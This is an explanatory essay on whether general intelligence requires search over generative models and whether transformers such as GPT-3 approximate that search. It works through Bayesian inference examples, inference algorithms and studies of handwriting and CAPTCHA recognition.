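# Does general intelligence require search over generative models, and do large language models carry out that search when they run?

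## The claim and the concepts it uses

Large language models are neural networks that predict text, and nearly all of them share one design, the transformer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, an AI with the breadth and independence of human thought. Whether language models can become AGI depends partly on what kind of computation general intelligence needs and what kind a transformer carries out. In July 2020 Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, published a conjecture about both in an online essay, *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* He suggested that people think by searching through a huge stock of generative models, which are models of how things come about, until they find a combination that explains what they observe or gets them what they want. He thought GPT-3, then the largest language model, had learned to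 imitate that search, but only poorly, and that a bigger version might never match it.

GPT-3 was then weeks old. Its developer, OpenAI, had described it in May in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) and began admitting outside users to a private trial in July. The network had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, against 1.5 billion in its predecessor GPT-2, and the increase in size seemed to bring new abilities. Brown and colleagues gave the model new tasks by placing a few worked examples in its input, with no further training, and found that larger versions were much better at using the examples. *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) quoted a developer who said that playing with it felt like seeing the future, and Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, who thought the hype was "way too much".

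Others were even more doubtful. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, asked whether GPT-3 was an important step towards AGI and reported tests in which its grasp of reality was poor. Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, reviewed the year in December and advised against any use of GPT-3 in which the truth of the output matters. Byrnes wrote for readers who might think a scaled-up transformer would obviously reach general intelligence, and his first aim was to persuade them that the question was open.

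### What a transformer does

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the network as a vector, a long list of numbers, together with information about its position. The vectors then pass through a series of layers (96 in GPT-3). In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately.

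In attention, the layer multiplies the current vector at each position *i* by three fixed matrices, which yields a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. It scores every position *j* up to and including *i* by how well the key at *j* matches the query at *i*. It turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

output at *i* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, where *a*ᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

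and *d* is the length of the key vectors. In "she lifted the purple jar and dropped it", the position of "it" might draw heavily on the position of "jar". The matrices are the same for every input, but the proportions are not, so one trained network can route information in a different pattern for each sentence. A commenter under Byrnes's essay pointed out that an ordinary feedforward network has nothing of the kind. Byrnes granted that this probably widens the range of possible calculations, though he did not see why anyone should count it as learning.

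Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives. The running sum is called the residual stream, and it lets later layers use what earlier layers computed. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again. Each run is called a forward pass and yields one token.

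Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Nothing computed in layer 7 can reach layer 4, at the same position or any later one, as Byrnes and one of his critics agreed in the discussion under a later essay, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). To get a result back to the lower layers, the model has to write a token and read it in again. So a single pass allows only a fixed number of steps that build on one another, however hard the question is.

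The numbers in the matrices are the weights. Training sets them by gradient descent. A program compares the network's prediction with the token that came next, nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens. The vectors, queries, proportions and so on are the activations, which exist only while the network processes a particular input. Developers of current systems train a model, freeze it and then deploy it, so conversations with users don't change the weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes. When GPT-3 picked up a task from examples in its input (typically between 10 and 100 of them), it therefore adapted only through its activations. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this by its standard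 name, in-context learning. Byrnes's doubts were about what it takes to get a new idea into the weights, not about whether activations could adapt quickly and flexibly.

### Generative models and two kinds of inference

A discriminative model maps data straight to an answer. Give one a picture of a handwritten digit and it returns "7", or a probability for each of the ten digits, without any account of how people write sevens. A generative model covers the other direction. It captures how pictures of a seven come about, and so can produce new ones or assign a probability to a picture that someone has supplied. With ten such models, one per digit, a program can recognise a picture by finding the digit that makes it most probable, using Bayes' rule:

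p(digit | picture) ∝ p(picture | digit) × p(digit)

A system can try ten candidate models one after another, but when candidates are built by combining thousands of smaller models, there are too many to try this way, so the system has to search.

Byrnes cares about the difference because the generative direction is often far simpler. For example, it is easy to work out what happens when you differentiate both sides of an equation. He thought that a model that could immediately infer the first step of a proof from the theorem, and answer any other question of this sort, would be far too complex to learn, whereas a modest forward model can often find the step by trying many possibilities. One commenter objected that telling cats from dogs is easier than drawing them. Byrnes replied that the fair comparison is with imagining a cat, since the hard part of drawing is getting the image onto paper,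 but he conceded that pictures were a less clear case for him than proofs and inventions.

"Generative model" has two senses here. No one disputes that a language model is a generative model of text, and GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". Byrnes's conjecture concerns whether the network, in order to predict the next word, internally searches through many generative models of the things the text is about.

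"Inference" also has two meanings. Statisticians use it to mean working out how probable each hypothesis is given the data, which can be called "probabilistic inference" to avoid ambiguity. Engineers use it to mean running a trained model, as opposed to training it, and Brown and colleagues write of "inference-time" examples in this sense. Byrnes uses both meanings. He writes of "probabilistic generative model inference" in the essay and of "word-inference" in the comments, where he means the run that produces one word. In these terms, he conjectures that a transformer, at inference time, carries out something like probabilistic inference.

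### The claim in three steps

The first step is the claim that general intelligence plausibly needs a search over generative models. Besides the simplicity of the forward direction, Byrnes gave several reasons. A search can keep improving its answer for as long as it runs, as when a viewer suddenly spots a camouflaged animal. Models that can be recombined should need less data and cope better with unfamiliar cases. The machinery that explains an observation can also support prediction, counterfactual reasoning and deliberation. Byrnes claimed only that the need for search was plausible. At the end of the list, he asked whether the approach was essential and answered that it kind of felt that way, "but maybe I'm anthropomorphizing".

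Byrnes's second step is about GPT-3. He pictures the brain first activating the most promising models, which then exchange messages about their predictions. Contradictory models compete, and the process repeats until a consistent set remains. He proposed that this is more or less exactly what GPT-3 learned to approximate, and that one layer could stand in for one round of message-passing. He thought GPT-3's architecture suited this process because attention can link the few models that bear on each other, the residual stream lets each round make a small correction, and 96 layers allow many rounds. He offered this as a hypothesis he had not worked out in detail, and he had no measurements of GPT-3's activations to support it.

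Then comes the step that carries the pessimism: the approximation is poor. An algorithm written to search generative models will do that and only that. A transformer, Byrnes argued, will imitate the search only within the range that its training data cover, and since the same architecture can learn all sorts of unrelated calculations, it will need more data to arrive at this one. He listed three deficiencies that he expected to follow:

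- Training a transformer takes so many examples that it will struggle to learn, let alone invent, concepts that people are not already using.
- The fixed number of layers caps the quality of the search, so the network cannot get further by thinking for longer.
- Because one kind of computation is imitating another, the imitation will break down in odd ways on inputs unlike the training data.

Byrnes put the first of these ahead of the others and said he was not too sure about the third. His confidence in the whole essay was "very low", and he nearly deleted it without posting it. In 2023 he added a note at the top telling readers not to assume that he still agreed with all or even most of it. He did not say there what he had changed his mind about, so the conjecture has to be judged without relying on his support.

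His doubts about language models did outlast it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he said, without arguing for it there, that he expects them never to reach superintelligence. In the 2026 essay, Byrnes makes a narrower argument that a network with frozen weights cannot reproduce what a learner gains by changing its weights over millions of steps. He warns readers not to infer from this that language models cannot reach superintelligence. His argument conflicts with much current work. According to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), the field largely treats lasting learning as a matter of managing what is in the model's context.

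### Four questions that run together

To conclude from this argument that scaled-up transformers will not become AGI, one must show both that general intelligence requires search over generative models and that transformers will not do that search well enough. They might fail because no setting of the weights would do it well enough, or because training does not find such a setting. If the conclusion is about AI systems rather than transformers alone, one must also show that nothing built around the transformer can make up the shortfall. Evidence about one of these points is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

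An early commenter on the essay thought that Byrnes had described something central to how humans think but had made no case that intelligence requires it. That seems right. Even if the brain does work this way, which is contested, that would only show that the method is sufficient for intelligence, not that it is necessary.

*Can a transformer represent it?* Some networks can in principle emulate any algorithm, that is, get the same results by other means, but they may do so very inefficiently. Byrnes's example was Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure for exploring possible moves and their consequences, which DeepMind engineers wrote by hand into the game-playing program AlphaZero. He guessed, with low confidence, that a generic recurrent network (one that feeds its activations back into itself) might run the same procedure a million times less efficiently, since it would have to use parallel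 hardware to mimic a serial computer and then use that to mimic a parallel algorithm. A recurrent network is a different architecture from a transformer, and after objections he restated the general point, which is that any given architecture can perform some computations only extremely inefficiently. This doesn't establish whether search over generative models is one of those computations for transformers, and his own second step suggests that they can run a rough version of it with a practical amount of computation.

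*Does training find it?* A network may be able to represent a solution that gradient descent never reaches. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* (2022) describes an experiment by Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon with the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die by a simple fixed rule. They built a small convolutional network (a type common in image recognition) that could compute the rule exactly, given the right weights, and trained it on more than a million random boards. It did not find the exact solution, and the smallest version could not learn to predict two steps ahead. Networks with many more weights than the task needs did better, but the number of extra weights they needed grew fast with the number of steps. These were tiny networks, not transformers, so the result shows only that training can fail to find a solution the network is able to represent.

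Byrnes allowed from the start that a larger system might supply what the network lacked, for example by joining it to tree search or an external memory. He told a commenter that he would not be shocked if some such addition filled the gaps he saw. Another commenter expected the first AGI to have a GPT-like module at its core without that module being "the whole story". The simplest addition is to let the model write out its reasoning, a practice now known as chain of thought. One reader had seen GPT-3 correctly answer questions it otherwise got wrong when the prompt led it to talk the problem through, and suggested that this undercut the argument from the number of layers. Byrnes answered, "Well, definitely to some extent", but doubted that the network could build much on its own notes if each forward pass had to interpret them afresh.

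### What "AGI" has to mean

The 2020 essay does not define AGI. *Foom & Doom 1* comes close to defining it when Byrnes writes that existing AIs are nowhere near able to draw up a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human intervention, whereas groups of people do such things without help from any outside intelligence. Here, AGI means an AI system that can take on an unfamiliar field or a project of that size and see it through unaided, learning whatever it needs on the way. This definition specifies what the system achieves but not how. If it required human-like thinking, the claim that AGI needs the search would be almost true by definition.

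The answer changes under a less demanding definition of general intelligence. Marcus and Davis describe AGI as AI that would let a machine reason broadly, much as humans do, without separate training for every task. A model might meet that definition by recombining concepts it already has. In the discussion under his 2026 essay, Byrnes agrees that recombination can achieve a lot. He thinks that someone who had read two billion lines of code could, without learning anything new, do programming tasks that take an expert eight hours. One of his critics there suggests that automating AI research may also be largely recombination, because the field's basic concepts are already in place. If so, language models could transform the world even if Byrnes is right about what they lack. To meet the stricter definition, they would also have to arrive at concepts that nobody has written down yet and build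 on them for years.

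## How search over generative models works

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Byrnes used the term "analysis by synthesis" for any algorithm that searches a collection of generative models for the one that best fits the input. To analyse a picture, such an algorithm works out how to synthesise it. A reader pointed out that computer graphics researchers call the idea "inverse graphics".

The system proposes a hypothesis about what produced the data and runs the matching generative model to predict what the data should look like. It scores how well the prediction fits the observed data and weights that score by how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. It then proposes another hypothesis, often a variation on the best one so far, and repeats these steps until it finds a good enough fit or runs out of time.

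### A worked example

Suppose a sorting machine photographs a smudged digit on an envelope and considers three hypotheses, that the writer meant a 1, a 7 or a 4. Before looking at the mark, it gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, perhaps because local postcodes contain a lot of ones. These are the priors. The generative model for each digit then supplies a likelihood, which is the probability that someone writing that digit would produce this mark. To get the posterior, which is the probability of a hypothesis given the data, Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by p(data), the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. With some invented likelihoods, the calculation goes like this:

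| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.042, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. The 1 started out more probable, but the 7 is now three times as probable as the 1, because a 7 would produce this mark five times as often as a 1 would. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. Any exact photograph is extremely improbable under every hypothesis, so real programs work with logarithms.

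The posterior also depends on which hypotheses the machine has considered. Suppose it now adds a 1 with a stray pen stroke across it, with a prior weight of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.5. Their product is 0.05, which raises the total to 0.092. The new hypothesis gets a posterior of 0.54, and the posterior of the 7 drops from 0.71 to 0.33. The earlier figure of 0.71 ranked the 7 only against the other hypotheses considered by then. If even the best hypothesis fits the data badly, the machine therefore has good reason to keep searching.

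The same loop can produce plans if a goal replaces the data. Byrnes gave the example of squeezing a book into a nearly full bag. The goal is to get the book inside, and the person searches through ways of turning the book and shuffling the contents until one works without ripping the bag.

### Three systems that read characters

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, wanted a classifier that would resist adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to a picture that make a network misclassify it. They trained ten generative models, one for each digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each model was a variational autoencoder, which pairs a decoder network that turns a short list of numbers, the code *z*, into a picture with an encoder network that guesses which codes could have produced a given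 picture.

To classify a picture *x*, the system looks inside each digit's model for the code that explains *x* best, and gives the digit *y* the score

ℓ*(*y*) = max over *z* of [ log p(*x* | *z*) − KL( N(*z*, σ) ‖ N(0, 1) ) ]

The first term rewards a decoded picture that is close to the real one. The second is a penalty that grows as the code moves away from the typical codes for that digit. For each picture, the system tries 8,000 random codes in each of the ten models, or 80,000 in total. It then improves the best code in each model with 50 steps of gradient descent, which change the code but not the network's weights. A final formula turns the ten scores into probabilities, with a small constant added so that the probabilities are nearly equal when no model fits.

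The system classified 99.0% of ordinary test pictures correctly, against 99.1% for a conventional convolutional network. When attackers could change a picture by a limited total amount, it still classified 80% correctly, compared with 8% for the conventional network and 35% for the best earlier defence. When attackers could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, its accuracy fell to 8%. A version that rounded pixels to black or white scored 77% against these attacks, and the earlier defence scored 88%. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that their design prevents attackers from computing gradients through it, which might make the results look better than they should. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was only 54%.

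Ten digits make a short list of hypotheses. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, gave their system a far larger space to search. Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) treats each handwritten character as a small program for moving a pen. To invent a character, it samples a number of strokes and builds each stroke from a library of short pen movements, in which one movement affects the probability of the next. It also decides where each stroke begins, which can be at a free position or at the start, at the end or somewhere along an earlier stroke. To write the character once, it runs the program with some wobble, warps the result and inks the pixels. For a program ψ, one act of writing θ and the resulting picture *I*, the joint probability is

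P(ψ, θ, *I*) = P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(*I* | θ)

To recognize a character, BPL reverses this process. A fast procedure proposes various ways a pen could have drawn the picture. BPL keeps the most promising, refines their curves and positions, tries local changes, and produces a short weighted list of programs that approximates the full posterior. In one published example, the top five programs had log-probabilities of −505, −593, −655, −695 and −723, so the first was far more probable than the others. To decide whether a second picture shows the same character, BPL refits these programs to it and calculates how probable the second picture is given the first.

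Lake and colleagues tested this on Omniglot, their collection of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems. In each trial, the system saw one picture of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. BPL was wrong 3.3% of the time, people 4.5% and a convolutional network 13.5%. A version of BPL that could use only one stroke per character was wrong 14.0% of the time, so BPL owed much of its success to building characters out of parts. BPL could also draw new examples of a character it had seen once. Judges who had to tell its drawings from human ones were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

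Neither of these systems had to cope with clutter. CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots, crowd letters together so that recognising a letter and separating it from its neighbours each depend on the other. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (George and colleagues, 2017) described a recursive cortical network that does both at once by passing messages between parts of a generative model. According to its developer, Vicarious, the network models contours separately from surfaces, and objects separately from their background. It read four types of CAPTCHA with accuracies between 57.1% and 66.6%. According to WGBH's *AI model fundamentally cracks CAPTCHAs, scientists say* (2017), George, a co-founder of Vicarious, said that previous attacks had exploited weaknesses in one particular type of CAPTCHA, which small changes could fix.

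The recursive cortical network also beat deep neural networks at reading text in photographs of real scenes, and George and colleagues report that it was 300 times as data-efficient. The documentation for its code, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, gives an accuracy of about 97.7% on the MNIST digits after 1,000 training examples.

In all three cases, the designers decided in advance what form an explanation could take: one of ten digits, a series of pen strokes, or a set of outlines and surfaces. The results are good evidence that the method works once someone has chosen a suitable space of hypotheses. They don't show whether it would work for a system that had to build such a space for the whole world.

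### Why exact search is infeasible

To get an exact posterior, a system has to add up prior times likelihood over every hypothesis. If an explanation consists of five parts in order, with 1,000 candidates for each part, there are 10¹⁵ explanations, and a computer that scored a million of them every second would take about 32 years. Yoshua Bengio and Edward Hu write in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* that exact probabilistic inference usually becomes intractable with even a modest amount of knowledge. Any practical version of the search is therefore an approximation, so it would be unfair to rule out a transformer just because it approximates.

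**Sampling.** One solution is to move among the hypotheses at random while spending more time on the probable ones. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, the program holds one hypothesis, proposes another and compares their products of prior and likelihood. The simplest version always accepts a better hypothesis, and accepts a worse one with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old. With the digits on the envelope, the program always accepts a proposed move from the 1 to the 7 and accepts the reverse a third of the time. If it proposes all moves with equal probability, the shares of time it spends on the three digits approach 0.24, 0.71 and 0.05. It never has to calculate the total of the products over all hypotheses, because that total cancels out of the ratio. But it can take a very long time to get from one good hypothesis to another when bad ones lie between them.

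**Message passing.** Most parts of an explanation directly affect only a few others. A probabilistic graphical model represents this as a network in which each node is an unknown and each link joins two unknowns that directly affect each other. For example, the middle letter of a three-letter word could be an A or an H, with the ink fitting both equally well. If the first letter is a T, its node might send the middle node the message "H 0.8, A 0.2", since H is more common after T. If the last letter is an E, its node might send "H 0.9, A 0.1". The middle node multiplies these messages by the evidence from the ink, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 for H and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 for A. Dividing 0.36 by the total, 0.37, gives a posterior probability of 0.97 for H.

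In practice the neighbours are uncertain too, so each of them averages over its own possibilities before it sends anything. The message from node *i* to node *j* is

*m*(*i*→*j*)(*x*ⱼ) = Σ over *x*ᵢ of *f*(*x*ᵢ) × *g*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) × (the messages into *i* from its other neighbours)

where *f* is the fit between a letter and the ink and *g* is how well two adjacent letters go together. An eight-letter string has 26⁸ possible readings, about 209 billion. Sending messages along the string in both directions takes fewer than 10,000 evaluations of letter pairs and gives the exact posterior for every letter. That works because the string has no loops. When the links form loops, the nodes have to keep exchanging messages in the hope that their beliefs settle down, and the answer is usually only approximate.

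This is the process Byrnes was referring to when he compared a transformer layer to one round of messages. In his picture of the brain, an active "bird" model sends out a low-confidence prediction that the "is flying" model is active too. He described the competition between contradictory models as "at least vaguely analogous" to message passing, so the resemblance is looser than in the calculation above.

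**Variational methods.** Here the program chooses a manageable family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusts one member of the family, *q*, until it is as close as possible to the posterior. It can't measure the distance directly without already knowing the posterior, but it can raise a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

log p(*x*) ≥ E_q[ log p(*x* | *z*) ] − KL( *q*(*z*) ‖ p(*z*) )

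The first term is the average fit under *q*, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as *q* departs from the prior. The gap between the two sides is the divergence between *q* and the true posterior, so raising the bound brings *q* closer to the posterior. For the digit on the envelope, the left side is the natural logarithm of 0.042, or −3.17. A *q* that puts all its probability on the 7 gives −3.51 on the right, and the gap is zero only when *q* is the true posterior. Schott and colleagues score each digit with a bound of this kind, fixing the width of *q* and searching for its best centre. If the family of distributions from which *q* is chosen is too simple, even its best member can miss an important alternative.

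### Amortised inference

The methods described so far start from scratch with every input. Amortised inference does most of the computation in advance, by training a network to output an approximate posterior immediately. A generative model can supply the training data. The developer picks hypotheses at random, runs the model forward to produce data from each, and trains the network to recover the hypothesis from the data. Each run produces a correctly labelled example and requires only computing time.

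*Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) reports a test of this approach on CAPTCHAs. The researchers wrote a generator, adjusted it to imitate each CAPTCHA style, and trained a separate network on the generated images for each style. The networks were fast and very accurate, but brittle. The researchers linked this brittleness to differences between the generated and real CAPTCHAs, and they made the networks more robust by improving the generator. A network trained this way also learns the generative model's mistakes.

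Byrnes thinks people do something similar. He suggests that the brain can "cache" the results of running its generative models, so that it can later look up answers in the reverse direction very quickly. He proposed this to explain how anyone could learn the inverse direction. They would first get a good generative model, then run it in many configurations and train a reverse model on the results. Bengio and Hu compare this to the way a scientist gets much faster at hard questions in her field after two decades of practice at solving problems, while someone without any schooling would have to work out each answer from scratch. *Inference methods for deep learning*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Isola, 2024), lists "amortized inference" as another name for training and groups search with the things a system does when it runs.

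Amortisation makes the claim that general intelligence requires search harder to interpret. A network could give good answers at inference time without searching if its training had covered enough similar cases. The claim would then have to be that some cases always fall outside that coverage and need a fresh search, or that the system has to search while it learns. Both versions are weaker and more plausible than the claim that all intelligent thought is search.

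Fast shortcuts can also be less reliable than search. A variational autoencoder's encoder is an amortised shortcut, and Schott and colleagues used it during training. At test time they used the 8,000 random codes instead, because the encoder is itself a neural network and adversarial perturbations can fool it. A system can also combine the two approaches by having a fast network propose hypotheses and then searching from those. BPL's quick first guesses at how the pen moved serve much the same purpose as the network's proposals.

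### Does a longer search give better results?

The first advantage Byrnes claimed for the approach was that its answers improve the longer it runs. A programmer, for example, can stare at a line of code for several seconds before spotting the syntax error. A program that remembers its best hypothesis can never end up with a worse score by running longer. If one random code in 1,000 lies close enough to the best explanation for gradient descent to reach it, 1,000 random tries would all miss 37% of the time, and 8,000 would all miss about 0.03% of the time.

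Random tries are much less likely to succeed in a large space. If only one hypothesis in 10¹⁵ is close enough, no practical number of random tries will help, and success depends almost entirely on how good the proposals are. Making good proposals takes knowledge, which the system must have learned or received from its designers.

A better score means a better answer only if the generative models are roughly right. A longer search in the digit classifier improves the scores of the nine wrong digits as well as the right one. To fix the classifier's poor scaling, Schott and colleagues suggested better and faster generative models and better training. So extra thinking time helps, but it can't make up for a lack of the right concepts.

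### Is the forward direction simpler to learn?

Byrnes's second claim was that generative models are simpler, and so easier to learn, than the discriminative models that would replace them. This is plainly true for some problems. A child can learn to multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051, but no comparably short rule takes 8,051 and returns the factors. Byrnes's proof example is similar because checking a step requires only the rule that justifies it and the lines it depends on. He likewise argues that, when inventing a better microscope, it is much easier to work out what a given arrangement of lenses, lasers and filters would do than to name one that meets the specification.

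The claim is harder to defend for pictures, as the objection about cats and dogs suggested. Byrnes replaced drawing with imagining in the comparison, and also argued that the two models have to be equally good. A program that could draw any possible eye, with all the variations in shape, texture, lighting and reflection, might still take fewer bits to write down than an eye detector of the same quality. Existing detectors look simple partly because they fail on unusual inputs, for example by detecting eyes in random static. The digit experiments lend this some support. Schott and colleagues started from noise and altered it to make a classifier report a digit with high confidence. The conventional network and the earlier defence both gave high confidence to unrecognisable images, but the group's own generative classifier did not.

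Still, the reply doesn't answer one part of the objection: a classifier can ignore whatever is irrelevant to the label, while a full generative model of a photograph has to account for the grass and the sofa as well as the cat. The drop from 99% on digits to 54% on small photographs suggests how quickly that becomes difficult. If only the label is needed, the discriminative model may well be simpler to learn.

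Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan analyzed a version of the question mathematically in 2002. They compared naive Bayes, a generative classifier that assumes the features of an example are independent once its class is known, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well, because it does not rely on that assumption. But naive Bayes needs fewer examples to get close to its own best performance. The number it needs can grow with only the logarithm of the number of features, whereas for logistic regression it can grow in proportion to the number of features. So the generative method tends to do better when data are scarce and to lose that advantage as data accumulate. Both are very simple classifiers, and neither searches through combinations of models, so the result is relevant to data efficiency but not to the proof and microscope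 cases.

Later work on Omniglot fits the same pattern, with a complication. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, collected error rates on their original test, in which all 20 characters come from one alphabet. The systems prepared for it on background alphabets that did not appear in the test:

| System | Kind | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets (two sets) | 30 alphabets plus artificial extra characters |
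|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | generative | 3.3% | 4.3%, 4.0% | – |
| Recursive cortical network | generative | 7.3% | – | – |
| Variational homoencoder | generative | 18.7% | – | – |
| Prototypical network | discriminative | 13.7% | 30.8%, 29.3% | 6.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | discriminative | – | – | 1.5% |

BPL's error rate rose only slightly when it was trained on just five alphabets, while the prototypical network's more than doubled. But the attentive recurrent comparator made fewer errors than BPL when its training data was augmented with rotated characters as extra classes and with randomly stretched and sheared images. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) still credited BPL with having held the record for this version of the test among systems that did not use such augmentation.

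The variational homoencoder is a generative model, yet it did worse than the prototypical network on the same 30 alphabets, so modelling how the data arise is not enough to make a system data-efficient. BPL also had a built-in account of pens and strokes and recordings of people drawing the background characters, whereas the neural networks learned from images alone. Lake and colleagues attribute BPL's efficiency to strong causal and compositional assumptions, which they call controversial. Their generative approach clearly adds range, since the same model that classifies a character can also divide it into strokes, draw it again and invent others in the same style, while a discriminative network can do only the task it learned.

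The inverse problem can still be hard when the forward model is simple. Go has only a few rules, yet Bengio and Hu note that playing it at champion level takes a very large neural network. A system with a compact model of the world has less to learn, but it must spend computation either on searching every time it runs or on training that lets it skip the search.

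## Whether compositionality requires such a search

Compositionality is the ability to build and understand new wholes from known parts and known ways of combining them. Someone who knows what purple looks like and what a jar looks like can recognise a purple jar without having seen one before. Byrnes described this, in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, as two generative models running at once, "purple" and "jar". In the comments, he argued that a separate model for each possible thing, like the ten models in the digit classifier, would never scale to the whole world. His argument can be set out in four premises:

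1. The situations a general intelligence has to deal with are combinations of parts, and there are far too many combinations to prepare for individually.
2. So no system can store a separate model of each situation.
3. It must therefore store models of the parts and combine them as situations arise.
4. Many combinations are possible in any situation and few of them fit, so the system has to search for one that does.

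Combining parts lets a system represent far more things than it stores. With 20 colours and 1,000 objects, it can represent 20,000 pairs using only 1,020 parts. If it also stores ten spatial relations, such as "on top of", it can represent four billion scenes containing two coloured objects, using only 1,030 parts. The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* adds that even with unlimited room, nobody could know in advance which models to store. Its example of a creature without such models is the Sphex wasp, which drags a stunned cricket to the edge of its nest and checks inside before bringing the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, up to 40 times.

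The first three premises are hard to deny. The fourth is the weakest, as the purple jar example shows. A program could score the 20 colours and the 1,000 objects separately and take the best of each. It would then recognise any of the 20,000 pairs after 1,020 evaluations, without comparing pairs, and neither the colour detector nor the object detector would have to be a generative model. This works because colour and shape barely constrain each other. As Byrnes put it, the two models either agree or make predictions about different things.

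Combining models can also be entirely mechanical, with no search. The Gradient's example is a pair of equations, *x* = 15 + *z* and 3*x* + 4 = *y*. Substituting the first into the second gives *y* = 3*z* + 49. This only requires that *x* mean the same thing in both equations.

Byrnes's other examples support his case better. He says there is no composite model for "stationary dancing", because "stationary" and "dancing" make contradictory predictions and compete for dominance. A listener who tried might still think of a dancer who moves only her arms, which gives some support to the idea that people look for a reading that works. If someone says "I have a banana blanket", the words name two things but not the relation between them. The blanket could have bananas printed on it or be made of banana peel, or the speaker could be joking. Byrnes thinks the listener spends a couple of seconds searching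 for the reading that best fits both the remark and everything else they believe. Scoring the parts separately won't work, since "made of" is a good guess for a wool blanket but not for a banana blanket.

Even so, the listener may not need to search. Anyone who has come across dinosaur pyjamas and flower curtains could have learned to guess straight away that the first noun describes the print, which would be amortised inference. Search becomes hard to avoid when the parts constrain one another and the combination is too unfamiliar for any learned guess to work. Some problems are surely like that, but premise 4 is a claim about all problems.

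### Where the argument comes from

The classic source is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticised the neural networks of their day. They observed that people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explained this by proposing that thoughts have parts that keep their meanings when rearranged, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement. A network could apparently learn either thought without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore argued that neural networks either fail to explain why the two abilities go together or explain it only by implementing a system of structured symbols.

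This is an argument for premise 3. It supports a need for reusable parts and structure-sensitive operations, but swapping "John" and "the girl" in a sentence takes no search. It also allows that a neural network might be compositional by implementing the right structure, which would depend on whether training produces that structure.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman listed compositionality among the ingredients of human-like learning, along with causal models and learning to learn. One of their examples of how quickly people learn was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. The neural network they discussed had trained on about 924 hours of play, while the human player had practised for two. A person can also take up a new goal at once, they noted,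 such as getting the lowest possible score. They thought people do this by building and using models of the game. But they accepted that working through such models can be too slow for everyday thought, and suggested that networks might learn to make the necessary guesses quickly.

Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, makes the same argument about present-day AI. He holds that intelligence starts with the capacity to model a changing world, and that language then lets people recombine pieces of all the models they have built. He expects systems that learn only from patterns in data to generalise weakly and unpredictably beyond their training. For example, he reports that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the AIME, a very hard mathematics contest for American high school students, but got less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. That is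 strange by human standards, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the model lacks some computation, or which one.

### The argument from data efficiency

An early commenter on Byrnes's essay thought he had undersold his case and gave a different argument for the same conclusion. The commenter wrote that learning from few examples depends on approximating Bayesian reasoning well, which on problems of this kind means having generative models or a good approximation to them. According to the commenter, GPT-style models never learn the general idea of a generative model, which would let them add new ones easily, so they must learn each new one "the hard way".

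The first step is reasonable, but it obscures how much depends on the prior. A Bayesian learner that starts with bad assumptions will also learn slowly, and the handwriting program BPL needed so few examples partly because its designers had built in knowledge of pens and strokes. The second step is too quick to draw conclusions about how a system works from the answers it gives. Amortised inference can give roughly the Bayesian answer without running a generative model when the answer is produced.

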